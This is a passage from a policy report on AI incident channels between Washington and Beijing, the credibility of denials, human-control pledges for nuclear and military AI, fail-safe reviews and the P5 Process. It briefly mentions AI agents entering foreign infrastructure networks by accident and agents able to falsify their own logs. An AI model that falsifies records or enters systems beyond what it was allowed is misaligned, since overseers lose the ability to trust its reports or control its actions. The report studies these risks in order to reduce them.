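The victim's reply matters almost as much, because only the victim can say whether the activity has stopped. The victim could confirm receipt, give the time of the last activity seen, and ask for particular records. Replying should not commit it to accepting the explanation, because a government that would have to call the event an accident would delay its reply until it had finished its own investigation. The victim may also want to hide how it found the intruder, so it could report that the activity continued without identifying the sensor that detected it.

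Each of these steps takes time, and most come before any message is sent through the channel. If detection took two days, domestic reporting one, and attribution and approval another two, the message would arrive on the fifth day. That would be much faster than 84 days but still too slow for a crisis in which forces were already moving. In such a crisis, a question from the victim would skip detection and domestic reporting.

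### When a denial is worth believing

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, writes that if AI agents reached sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A channel can carry that assurance, but the government receiving it still has to decide whether to believe it.

Suppose Chinese engineers find an American company's agent in the control network of a port during a tense week. Officials in Beijing think at first that there is a 20% chance it got there by accident. Washington then says the intrusion was not deliberate. An innocent government would say this with a probability of 0.9, since it might occasionally stay silent out of embarrassment or confusion. A guilty one would say it with a probability of 0.6. These numbers are illustrative. The rule used earlier for warning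 alarms gives the new chance of an accident:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66, or about 27%

The denial has moved Beijing only a little, because a liar would probably have sent it too.

Now suppose that Washington also has the company halt the system and share logs of what the agent did in the port's network. An innocent government would do this with a probability of 0.8 and a guilty one with a probability of 0.1, because it would lose the operation and might expose its planners. Looking at these steps alone:

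(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 ÷ 0.24, or about 67%

The second response is more convincing because a guilty government would lose much more by taking these steps than an innocent one, which had no use for the agent's presence in the port anyway. Expense alone would not make the response more convincing, since closing the US Treasury for a day would be very expensive and prove nothing about the port.

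The same numbers also show what happens if Washington fails to respond:

| What Beijing sees | Probability if accidental | Probability if deliberate | Chance of accident afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A denial | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| No denial | 0.1 | 0.4 | 6% |
| System halted and logs shared | 0.8 | 0.1 | 67% |
| No halt or no logs | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5% |

A denial adds only seven percentage points, but the lack of one subtracts fourteen, so even a channel that carried only denials would be worth having. It would keep an innocent government from looking guilty because it had no way to deliver a denial.

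The last row shows why negotiators should agree on steps that an innocent government can nearly always take. If China came to expect full logs after every incident, an innocent United States that withheld them to protect a company's secrets would look almost certainly guilty.

The less the receiver trusts the other government's innocence at the start, the stronger the evidence from these steps must be. If the receiver sees a 20% chance that the other government is innocent, raising it to 50% requires that an innocent government be four times as likely as a guilty one to take the steps. In the example, it is eight times as likely. If the agent had turned up in a nuclear command network during a war, Beijing might start at 5%, and the same halt and logs would raise this only to about 30%. If the countries had spent years honestly reporting small accidents to each other, Beijing might start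 at 50%, and the steps would raise this to 89%.

Honest reporting of minor incidents can therefore matter more than the quality of any single message. Early reporting also adds credibility, because a government that discloses its own AI agent's intrusion before the victim finds it gives up any advantage from the intrusion, which a government engaged in spying would rarely do.

The Hugging Face case shows a weakness in relying on logs. If agents can falsify records, an innocent government may unknowingly hand over a false account, and the victim will notice when it doesn't match its own records. Companies would need to keep a second record that their agents cannot access. The victim's records would also help, because two independent sets of logs that match are much harder to fake than one set.

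### What a report gives away

The most predictable objection is that a report reveals secrets, since a log may show what an agent can do, how the company directs it and how it got past another country's defences. VOA reports that Trump does not want to share the American technological lead with China, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how it protects sensitive information. Chinese officials also have reasons to be suspicious. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the Chinese economist Cui Fan says Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its advantage.

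The burden of reporting would also be uneven at first. Both incidents above involved an American company's agents, and American companies' accidents get a lot of press attention. Washington might send most of the reports, and Beijing might learn about American systems while saying little about its own.

A report can reduce this harm by logging only what the agent did in the victim's network, much of which the victim has already seen. The company can withhold the model, its instructions and everything it did elsewhere. Even a limited log can still reveal a vulnerability that an intelligence agency hoped to keep using. If the agent broke into a port or a hospital, losing that vulnerability usually matters less than the danger of leaving the other side to guess. Officials may disagree about which matters more when the target is a military network.

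Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the limited results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows. That is a reason to keep the reports short, but short reports could still be useful. The US and Soviet navies exchanged incident reports for years without sharing ship designs.

### Accidents as an excuse

A government could use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as a malfunction. It might even prefer AI agents for risky operations because it could blame a malfunction if the victim caught them.

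In the calculation, if every guilty government learned to send a denial as readily as an innocent one, with a probability of 0.9, a denial would leave the receiver's estimate at 20%. If guilty governments also learned to halt the system and hand over edited logs 40% of the time, those steps would raise the estimate to 33% instead of 67%.

Governments can already lie about accidents through an embassy or a press conference. A reporting channel would make lying easier, but it would also leave a record of each excuse, so a receiver who had seen repeated "malfunctions" would be less likely to believe the next one. This deterrent is weak in the first year, when there is no record, and against a government that expects to need only one lie.

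Negotiators could make the excuse less valuable by holding the operator's government responsible whatever the cause, much as the 1972 naval agreement does. That government would have to stop the activity, help repair the damage and explain how it would prevent another incident. The victim could accept the help without deciding whether it believed the excuse.

### Reaching the commanders in time

The third objection, and the most serious for nuclear risk, is that economic officials run the dialogue, while the people who decide whether to raise an alert are in the Pentagon and China's Central Military Commission. A notice might reach the Treasury within an hour but not reach a military command until the next morning.

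Melanie Sisson, also of the Brookings Institution, told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure, communication should quickly reach both leaders. She is right, but the same notice should also go immediately to a duty officer in each defence ministry, because contacting two presidents is a slow way to prevent an officer from misreading the information on his screen. Existing military links, or those promised in the unfinished memorandum, could carry the notice, and the civilian office could handle the technical questions that followed.

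Even with that connection, the channel would not help during a missile alert that left a government six minutes to decide. It could help when an agent is discovered in a warning network outside a crisis, or when one side's officers are beginning to treat a civilian failure as the start of a war, because those cases may leave hours or days to respond.

Placing the dialogue under the trade mechanism also exposes it to trade disputes. The 2013 American-Russian arrangement for cyber incidents used the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff were already exchanging messages every day. The AI dialogue depends on negotiators who also argue about tariffs and chips. Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent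 says*. If one government left the trade talks in protest, the incident channel might close too. A permanent office with its own staff, exempt from any suspension of the dialogue, would be more likely to stay open.

The two sides could test this channel before they need it. An expert from Tsinghua University quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China warns that malfunctioning AI could look like a deliberate attack, and suggests joint or parallel exercises on such scenarios. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. The Australian incident would make a good first exercise if planners set it in a Chinese or American military hospital during a tense week and measured how long a warning took to get from the company's engineers to the commander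 on the other side.

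## Pledges of human control and other confidence-building measures for military AI

In a human-control pledge, a state promises that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The pledge is meant to prevent one kind of AI failure, whereas the AI incident channel is for telling another government about a failure that has already happened. All five nuclear-weapon states have now made some version of this pledge, but their promises cover different things, and no state has explained how a foreign government could check its compliance.

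### What each of the five has promised

France, Britain and the United States made the first detailed promise in a joint working paper for the 2022 NPT review conference. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes their pledge to maintain "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The three states described this as long-standing policy.

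China made its clearest promise on 16 November 2024, when Xi met President Biden in Lima. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden left office two months later. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, repeated the commitment in an October 2026 report on the new incident channel, which suggests that Beijing still stands by it.

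Russia has made its pledge unilaterally. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, it stated that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" and called this approach "an immutable constant". Su and colleagues cite Western studies that found broad agreement among Russian experts that people should stay in charge of nuclear use.

In its report to the same conference, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases. Congress had made it US policy in 2024 that AI must not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions, so the promise has some basis in domestic law.

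| State | Promise on nuclear use | Document | Known military AI programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' accounts of the Biden-Xi meeting, 2024 | "Intelligentised" warfare, with AI at every level; AI to speed up command decisions |
| France | Human control and involvement in informing and executing decisions | Joint working paper, 2022 | A defence AI agency, founded in 2024 |
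| Russia | Human judgment plays "a decisive role" | Report to the NPT conference, 2026 | A defence ministry AI department, founded in 2022; the Poseidon nuclear-capable underwater drone |
| United Kingdom | Same as France | Joint working paper, 2022 | "Human-machine teaming"; a digital network linking sensors to weapons, planned for 2027 |
| United States | Same as France, with a human "in the loop" in all cases | Joint working paper, 2022; law of 2024; report to the NPT conference, 2026 | An "AI-first" strategy; AI in the work of the nuclear command; an Autonomous Warfare Command |

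The last column partly reflects how open each state is. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, found that most of the public literature on AI in nuclear command concerned the United States and that little was known about the other four. She reports that all five see value in AI for detecting threats early, understanding a situation and supporting decisions. All five also accept the idea of keeping humans in the loop, though it is unclear how far they agree on what that means.

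American officials have said the most about using AI in nuclear forces. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it analyse huge amounts of data. This use is compatible with the American pledge of human control if people still control the critical steps, but it shows how much AI a state can use while keeping such a pledge.

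On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (AUTOWARCOM) to expand the US military's use of AI and drones, according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report (Frudd, 2026). Little else about the command is public. Its drones will probably be conventional, so the nuclear pledges would not apply to them. Less than two months later, Trump and Xi reportedly agreed on a much broader promise that would cover such drones.

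### The Trump-Xi understanding of November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that no major military operation "should be launched without a human being involved", The Straits Times reported.

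Bessent's versions differ widely in scope. A rule about "any" military decision would cover the guns on many warships that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, and both navies would have to change how they use them. Almost nothing would change if the rule covered only the decision to launch a major operation, since no government is known to leave that choice to software. Trump said he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

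According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account, Xi called for keeping AI under human control but did not mention military decisions. ANP's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels* reports that China's embassy in Washington used the same general wording. China is not known to have confirmed Bessent's version.

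Xi had also used his phrase before, at the White House on 24 September, when he said that AI development should always be "under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). Before that meeting, Trump had written that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is". By November, Trump was talking about moderate safety rules, while Xi's public position had hardly changed.

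Xi may have agreed to the military promise in private and preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a specific commitment. The public evidence fits both explanations. Some press coverage has made the agreement sound firmer than it is. Rediff's headline, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), for example, goes further than Bessent did. The declaration that Xi, Putin and Trump issued on the same day, which Global Times published in full, does not mention AI.

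The 2024 promise covers only nuclear weapons, but collisions and mistaken attacks are much more likely to involve conventional forces. The understanding would therefore be an important addition if both governments confirmed it. For now, the 2024 promise is the stronger commitment because both governments published it. Trump and Xi could make the understanding equally strong at the G20 summit by issuing one agreed sentence defining which military actions count as major.

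### What "human control" leaves open

Su and colleagues point out that governments use several terms for human control without agreed definitions. A human "in the loop" usually means that a person must approve an action before the system takes it. A human "on the loop" can stop the system, but it will act if nobody intervenes. With a human on the loop during a missile alert, a weapon could fire before an officer has finished reading the screen.

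China and the United States also define NC3 differently. Su and colleagues report that in China, NC3 refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems. The American definition also includes situational awareness, planning, decision-making and the direction of forces. If both governments pledged to keep NC3 under human control, their pledges could cover different things.

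The pledges themselves differ in how much of the process they cover. A literal reading gives the following results:

| Step | Biden-Xi wording, 2024 | French, British and American wording, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a satellite signal as a missile | Software may do it alone | Needs a person if the step is critical |
| Select targets and draw up options | Software may do it alone | Needs a person if the step is critical |
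| Recommend an option to the leader | Software may do it alone | Needs a person if the step is critical |
| Decide to use nuclear weapons | Needs a person | Needs a person |
| Carry out the order | Not covered | Needs a person if the step is critical |

The 2022 wording is better because it covers the information a leader relies on. But the three states did not say which actions are "critical" or what a person must do for an action to count as controlled. For example, an officer who glances at a model's output and forwards it is involved in some sense, but the states did not say whether that is enough.

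A state can keep the 2024 promise of human control even if software shapes the outcome more than the president does. Suppose one model reports incoming missiles, and a second lists three possible responses and recommends one, but leaves out the option of waiting for the radars to confirm the attack. If the president chooses the recommended response with four minutes left, the president has still made the decision. Kimball warns about menus like this, which some advocates of military AI favour for choosing targets quickly during a war.

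Something similar reportedly happened with a conventional operation. CCTV, citing a CNN report of September 2026, reported that an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot that misidentified a merchant ship's cargo. The resulting intelligence report said the ship was carrying nuclear material, and US forces prepared to board it. Shortly before the operation, officers rechecked the report and discovered that AI had helped produce it.

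CCTV's account is dramatic, and Chinese state television has reasons to welcome an American mistake. But if the main facts are right, a person was in the loop at every stage. An analyst asked the question and passed on the answer, and officers planned the boarding. This safeguard worked only when someone asked where the information had come from. It would therefore help to require every intelligence report to state which parts came from a model and whether anyone had checked them against another source.

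The pledges rule out a machine starting a nuclear war by itself, which is probably the least likely way for AI to cause escalation. In most paths to escalation involving AI, a person makes the decision, but they may give the order because software has misled them, as could happen with a false alarm, a mistaken shootdown or an automated recommendation.

A more useful pledge would describe the human role at each step, such as who has the power to reject a warning, what information that person sees apart from the model's conclusion, and what happens if they do nothing before time runs out. The last point matters most for inadvertent or accidental launch, because an officer's confusion or absence could lead to war if the system fires by default, but would only cause delay if firing requires approval.

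### Why a human-control pledge is hard to verify

Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit a base and check how many warheads a missile carried. Human control depends on software and procedures, which are much harder to inspect. To confirm that a launch system needs human approval, a foreign inspector would have to study the code and the equipment running it. No nuclear-armed state would allow this, because an inspector who understood the system well enough to certify it might also learn how to disable it.

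Even a complete inspection would not confirm human control for long. Engineers could install different software the next day. The system could also have a wartime setting that is off in peacetime. The Soviet Perimeter system worked roughly this way and was meant to be activated in a crisis. An inspector visiting at a calm time might have seen people at every console and no sign of what would happen if contact with the leadership was lost.

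An operator's presence also does not prove that a person is in control. Inspectors would have to know whether the operator had time to think, had seen independent evidence and could refuse without being punished. The answers depend on training and military culture, and the state's own commanders may not know them until a real alarm.

Some related promises are easier to check because they concern physical objects. Kahn proposes that nuclear-armed states agree to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed platforms such as drone aircraft and submarines. Ballistic missiles have no crew either, but she treats them separately because people decide whether to launch them. A nuclear-capable aircraft designed without a cockpit would be hard to keep secret for years. The US Air Force has already said that its B-21 bomber, which can fly with or without a crew, will carry nuclear weapons only with a crew aboard.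 A rival could not confirm this for each flight, but it could observe how American crews train.

Russia would probably object to Kahn's proposal because of Poseidon, its nuclear-powered underwater drone. President Putin announced a successful test in October 2025. An agreement could exempt existing systems, but this would let Russia keep the kind of weapon the rule is meant to prevent.

### Whether an unverifiable pledge is worthless

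States are likely to keep a pledge of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons because it matches what they already want to do. A state gains an advantage by secretly breaking a limit on warheads, but a leader who secretly let software decide on nuclear war would mostly lose power over that decision. Kahn notes that human confirmation has been standard practice for decades, so a pledge to continue it requires no concession to an adversary.

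This reasoning may not apply to a ruler who expects to die in a surprise attack and wants a system that retaliates afterwards. Schwartz and Horowitz also argue that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible. But an automated threat only deters a rival that knows about it, so a government seeking that advantage would have to announce that it was breaking its pledge. A pledge offers little protection against a secret backup like Perimeter. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter largely hidden, so its main value was to reassure Soviet leaders that someone would avenge them.

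Refusing to make the pledge would also make other governments more suspicious. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival has automated its nuclear retaliation. Suppose also that a government that had not automated it would make the pledge with a probability of 0.95, and one that had would still make it with a probability of 0.8, since lying is easy. Under the rule used earlier for warning alarms, hearing the pledge lowers Beijing's estimate only to about 27%, while a refusal raises it to 63%. These numbers are illustrative, but the example shows why a government that has not automated its retaliation should make even a pledge that nobody can check, and why it should be slow to withdraw one.

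A pledge can also influence the state that makes it. An American officer who objects to a new system can point to the 2024 law, and members of Congress can ask how the Pentagon is complying. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills on human accountability and skills in the military use of AI, but Congress had passed neither by late November. Such pressure is weaker in Russia and China, where no independent legislature oversees the armed forces. An engineer there might still find it easier to question a dangerous design by quoting the president than by disagreeing with a general.

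The more serious objection is that a pledge may create false confidence. Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but clearly insufficient, and says the major nuclear-weapon states have not held sustained talks on how each would put it into practice. Su and colleagues warn that governments may change their positions if they come to value responding at machine speed. If the five states go no further than the pledge, they will have spent their effort on a point they already agreed on.

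The 2022 pledge of human control is worth having because it requires very little of the states that make it and gives later talks a starting point. It should count for little in a crisis. A government that saw signs that another state had an automated launch system would be right to believe its intelligence over the pledge.

### The UN resolution, the Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Other countries have tried to get the nuclear-weapon states to say more about human control. On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution, as quoted by Kimball, urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control and oversight of any such system, and stating that these systems will not autonomously initiate decisions on nuclear use.

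"Operationalizing" the principle is the demanding part, because governments would have to explain how they will keep control. The Russian and American reports of 2026 affirm the principle, but the passages Kimball quotes do not explain how it works in practice. In the 2022 paper, Britain and France also affirm it without explaining this. China's promise is one sentence in the accounts of the 2024 meeting. The Assembly cannot force any of the five to give more detail.

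Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI they use in nuclear command, and on their safeguards, to a standing group of government experts. He acknowledges that informal exchanges on military AI under another resolution, 80/58, have been inconclusive. A smaller group with a narrower subject might do better, but its members could discuss only what the nuclear-armed states chose to tell them.

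The voluntary, US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in February 2023, covers military AI more generally. Endorsing states accept, among other things, that they should test their systems and be able to deactivate any that behave in unintended ways. The original draft also included the nuclear promise from the 2022 paper, but the published version does not. The three states that issued that paper had not abandoned their promise, but dropping the clause lost a chance for dozens of other governments to support it.

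A series of summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in the same month. The Dutch hosts did not invite Russia, but the United States and China both supported the summit's modest call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, states produced a Blueprint for Action that included human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. Britain, France and the United States endorsed it, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text, and the United States and China were not among them.

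| Document | China | France | Russia | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| REAIM text, 2026 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

China's preference for the United Nations as the main forum can explain at most part of why it has stayed away from American and Western-led texts, since it supported the REAIM call in 2023. By September 2024, it was being asked to endorse more specific commitments. Russia has long argued that talks on autonomous weapons belong in the existing UN group of experts in Geneva, where decisions need consensus, so Russia can block them.

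The American change is the most important one in the table. Kimball says diplomacy on these principles stalled because the second Trump administration wants to adopt autonomous weapons and military AI faster. He also thinks REAIM covers too many subjects to deal properly with nuclear weapons. Britain and France have the most consistent records, but the dangerous encounters described earlier mostly involve American forces meeting Chinese or Russian ones. None of these texts has been accepted by all three of those governments.

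### Testing practice and marks on uncrewed craft

A government could reassure others more by describing how it tests military AI than by repeating that humans are in control. Without sharing the model, its training data or the test results, it could explain which conditions it tests, who approves a system for use, and what kind of failure would make it withdraw one.

The other side would then have some basis for judging a later claim that a system had malfunctioned. It might also copy a good method, which would benefit both states because each is safer if its rival's warning system works properly. American officials set a precedent in the early 1960s when they spoke publicly about the coded locks they were fitting to nuclear weapons, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar.

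Armed forces are likely to resist because an adversary that learns how a system fails may be able to make it fail. A description of test conditions could also show which ones the testers forgot. The political obstacles are largest between Washington and Beijing, each of which suspects the other of using safety talks to learn about its technology. The two governments could start with civilian models, as Bessent has suggested, though the results would reveal little about a radar or a targeting system.

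Unofficial experts have made more progress than their governments. In the project that Saltini describes, specialists from all five states compared the risks in confidential meetings and took part in two exercises on how a crisis might develop if one side believed its rival had put AI into nuclear command. Saltini recommends that officials discuss human control directly with each other, while unofficial meetings work on practical ways to assure it. This division is sensible because a retired general or an engineer can discuss a hypothetical failure without admitting that it has happened.

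Marking uncrewed craft, as suggested earlier for encounters at sea, would disclose much less. A mark would help a foreign captain recognise a malfunction, but he would also know that nobody would die if he seized or rammed the vessel. States would refuse to mark drones that they use for secret surveillance or want to deny owning. Marking therefore best suits craft that operate openly near other countries' warships.

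### Functions kept free of AI

Kimball's Arms Control Association proposes "firebreaks" in nuclear command, points where automated action must stop until a person approves the next step. Software that supports early warning would remain physically disconnected from the authority to launch. States would also agree not to use AI to select targets for nuclear war plans or to choose new targets after nuclear weapons had been used.

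A physical gap is a stronger safeguard against accidental launch by a machine than an instruction in software, because a bug or an intruder can change an instruction but cannot add a missing cable. The gap also gives people time. It does not protect against bad advice, because information still has to cross it, usually when a person reads one screen and types or speaks the result. If the person believes a false warning, the disconnected system will still launch.

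The word "AI" also needs a definition. Saltini notes that nuclear command systems have used rule-based software, an early form of AI, since the Cold War. A ban on all AI would require states to remove equipment they have relied on for decades. She proposes a moratorium on high-risk models, which a scoring system would identify. She considers large language models especially dangerous because they are unreliable and their reasoning is hard to examine. Her approach is more practical than a total ban because it permits simple software whose behaviour engineers can predict.

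Each state would list the functions it had promised to keep free of certain kinds of AI, without having to disclose how those functions worked. The five could probably agree on a short list containing the order to launch and its authentication, since none is known to want an AI model involved in either. They are much less likely to agree on warning or decision support, because all five see military value in using AI for both.

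American plans to connect nuclear and conventional command systems more closely are a particular problem because a model introduced to manage conventional targets could begin to influence nuclear planning without anyone deciding that it should. A list of functions kept free of AI would help even if no other state believed it, because American engineers would have to know where each function began and ended.

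### National fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a government examines its own nuclear forces and command systems for ways someone could use a weapon by mistake or without authority. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Space Security and Stability* calls on every nuclear-armed state to strengthen its safeguards and suggests such reviews as one way to do so. The group points out that these reviews need no negotiation, treaty or verification.

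A review should find faults like the link between NORAD's test software and its live displays in 1979, or Russia's failure to pass the 1995 rocket notice to its radar crews. A reviewer of an AI-enabled system could ask whether two supposedly independent models were trained on the same data, whether operators could see each sensor's results separately, and how long the system could run without its model. The reviewer could also insert an unannounced false alarm and record whether anyone questioned it.

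A government could benefit from a review even if it kept the whole report secret, whereas most confidence-building measures achieve little unless another state believes them. The reviews help most against accidental escalation and much less against inadvertent escalation, because a system can pass every internal test and still look threatening to other states.

A state could help with that by announcing that it had finished a review, naming the subjects it covered and describing one or two changes it had made. The leadership group asked the five states to consider a joint statement supporting fail-safe measures at the NPT conference that began in April 2026. The group hoped such measures would also lead to new talks on risk reduction, which is plausible because officials who have just examined their own weaknesses will have better questions to ask each other.

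Resistance is likely to come from inside each government. Commanders may fear that a written list of weaknesses will leak, and officials who bought a system will not want an inquiry into it. A review that reports to the same commanders may also be too lenient. Such a review would be more credible if some reviewers came from outside the nuclear forces and reported directly to the head of government.

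Britain and France would be good candidates to go first. Both have signed every recent text on responsible military AI, their arsenals are small enough to review completely, and neither would need agreement from the United States, Russia or China.

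## The P5 Process and its work on strategic risk reduction

A government can carry out a fail-safe review alone, but most other remedies need a second government to agree, and a few would work best with all five nuclear-weapon states. The P5 Process is the only regular forum in which officials from all five discuss their nuclear forces together. Since 2009 they have held some useful conversations and produced definitions and declarations, but they have not created a hotline, a duty to notify each other or a rule of conduct.

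### How the process works

Britain's defence secretary proposed the talks in February 2008, and the five first met in London in September 2009. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces the early joint statements. In London the five discussed sharing definitions of nuclear terms and information about their doctrines, and agreed to look for ways to cooperate after a nuclear accident. They held further conferences in Paris, Washington and Geneva between 2011 and 2013. In Washington the visiting delegations toured the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center and saw how its staff handled notices under several agreements. As of 2026, Britain, China and France have no equivalent office.

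The process has no founding treaty, secretariat or budget. One of the five states coordinates it for about a year at a time, proposing the agenda and arranging and chairing the meetings. Under-secretaries or deputy foreign ministers, known as "principals", attend the senior meetings, while lower-ranking diplomats and experts hold working-level meetings. The five heads of state have never met in this format, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

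Every decision in the P5 Process requires consensus. Countryman writes that disagreements about timing, venue, agenda and rank have long given governments an excuse to avoid more intensive work. Even when all five agree, their commitments are political and not legally binding. Sahil Shah, writing in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), points out that the process was not designed for negotiations. It is therefore fairer to judge it by whether it has helped the five understand each other than by its lack of treaties, but most of the evidence is confidential. The French commentary in the same series defends this secrecy, arguing that it lets officials talk openly about sensitive matters.

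France is the current coordinator. It took over from Britain in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Advances Progress Under Northwood Declaration* (2026).

| Coordinator | Period | Publicly known meetings |
|---|---|---|
| France | Until August 2022 | Paris, December 2021 |
| United States | 2022–23 | Cairo, June 2023 |
| Russia | 2023–24 | Riyadh, February 2024; Geneva, July 2024 |
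| China | 2024–25 | Dubai, December 2024 |
| United Kingdom | September 2025 to September 2026 | Two by the time of its report to the 2026 Review Conference, the later in December 2025 |
| France | Since September 2026 | New York, October 2026 |

Countryman had urged Britain to hold nine or ten meetings during its year. He also recalls that most non-nuclear states welcomed the process, although some called it a "cartel" for preserving a nuclear monopoly.

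### Glossaries, a working paper and a joint statement

In 2011 the five states set up a working group, led by China, to write a glossary of nuclear terms. They published it in 2015 and prepared a second edition for the next review conference. A glossary can prevent two delegations from using a translated word for different things, as Chinese and American officials may do with "NC3". But the first edition took four years, even though it dealt with weapons that had existed for decades. Governments can also reach agreement by keeping a definition vague.

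In December 2021 the five submitted a joint working paper on strategic risk reduction for the review conference that met the following August. They agreed that risk reduction is meant to make nuclear use less likely and that it complements disarmament. The paper created no new duties, but this agreement was a modest gain because some non-nuclear states suspect the five of offering risk reduction as a substitute for disarmament.

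On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the five states issued the process's best-known product, a statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had first endorsed that sentence in 1985. The five leaders also called avoiding war among themselves and reducing strategic risks their "foremost responsibilities", according to the text in commonspace.eu's *Nuclear weapons states issue a joint statement*. Countryman says each of the five insisted on adding words that diluted the original sentence. For example, the leaders declared that nuclear weapons should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war", which is how each state already justifies its arsenal.

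Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. Within days, Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto special alert, and Russian officials later made repeated nuclear threats. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in the war, but fear of the consequences explains that better than the statement does. The statement has been more useful as a standard that other governments can cite against Russia.

### What survived the invasion of Ukraine

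The principals have not met since December 2021. Countryman reported in 2025 that officials two ranks lower had continued to meet, though less often, and had limited their discussions to nuclear posture and risk reduction. These meetings were the only meaningful contact between Russian nuclear officials and their Western counterparts. Some participants found them more substantive than the senior-level meetings. The five states' ambassadors stopped holding their regular lunches in Geneva and Vienna in 2022.

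China convened a discussion of nuclear doctrines in Dubai in December 2024 and reported that all five states considered it timely for avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. Shah, however, describes the doctrine exchanges as largely static, with formal presentations that do not test how one state would interpret another's behaviour. For example, a Russian official can learn British policy from such a presentation, but not what a British officer would conclude if Russia dispersed its mobile missiles.

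The risk reduction talks have mostly concerned the causes of nuclear danger, on which the five are unlikely ever to agree. Shah says Russia, and China to a lesser extent, have resisted new measures, although both have recently been willing to discuss specific tools. Western governments share responsibility for the narrow agenda. They have refused to conduct "business as usual" with Russia, and Britain has been cautious about adding subjects or raising the rank of the participants. This is an understandable way to protest against an invasion, but it leaves the officials who could discuss a new danger with little permission to act on it.

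### AI and the 2026 Review Conference

No public evidence shows that AI has entered the official agenda. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) said the process did not include discussion of AI and nuclear weapons. In April 2026 Shah still described the lack of structured work on AI as a growing gap. That month the French foreign minister listed subjects he wanted the five to discuss during the year, including strategic risks, nuclear testing and the production of material for weapons, but he did not name AI.

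Officials from the five states met again in New York in the week of 5 October 2026. They did not publicise the meeting, and no government has described what it covered, so the officials could have discussed AI. The atmosphere was poor. The Arms Control Association reports that on 8 October Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, gave a public presentation repeating American accusations that China and Russia had secretly tested nuclear weapons, and that several diplomats called the presentation "confrontational".

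The NPT Review Conference, which ran from 27 April to 22 May, gave all treaty members a chance to ask the five for work on AI. The first draft of its final document referred to keeping human control over nuclear weapons and to measures against the risks of new technology, including entanglement and interference with command systems. Negotiators had dropped both references by the fourth revision, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). They kept a general reference to discussing the risks and benefits of new technologies, and fuller passages on crisis communications and contacts between armed forces.

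InDepthNews (2026) reports that Russia alone had opposed the AI wording in earlier drafts. If this is right, Russia objected to a shared version of a principle it had affirmed in its own report to the same conference. It may have disliked the wording, or feared that a shared text would lead to questions about systems such as Poseidon.

The other four nuclear-weapon states also helped weaken the document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five worked together "methodically" to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their nuclear weapons.

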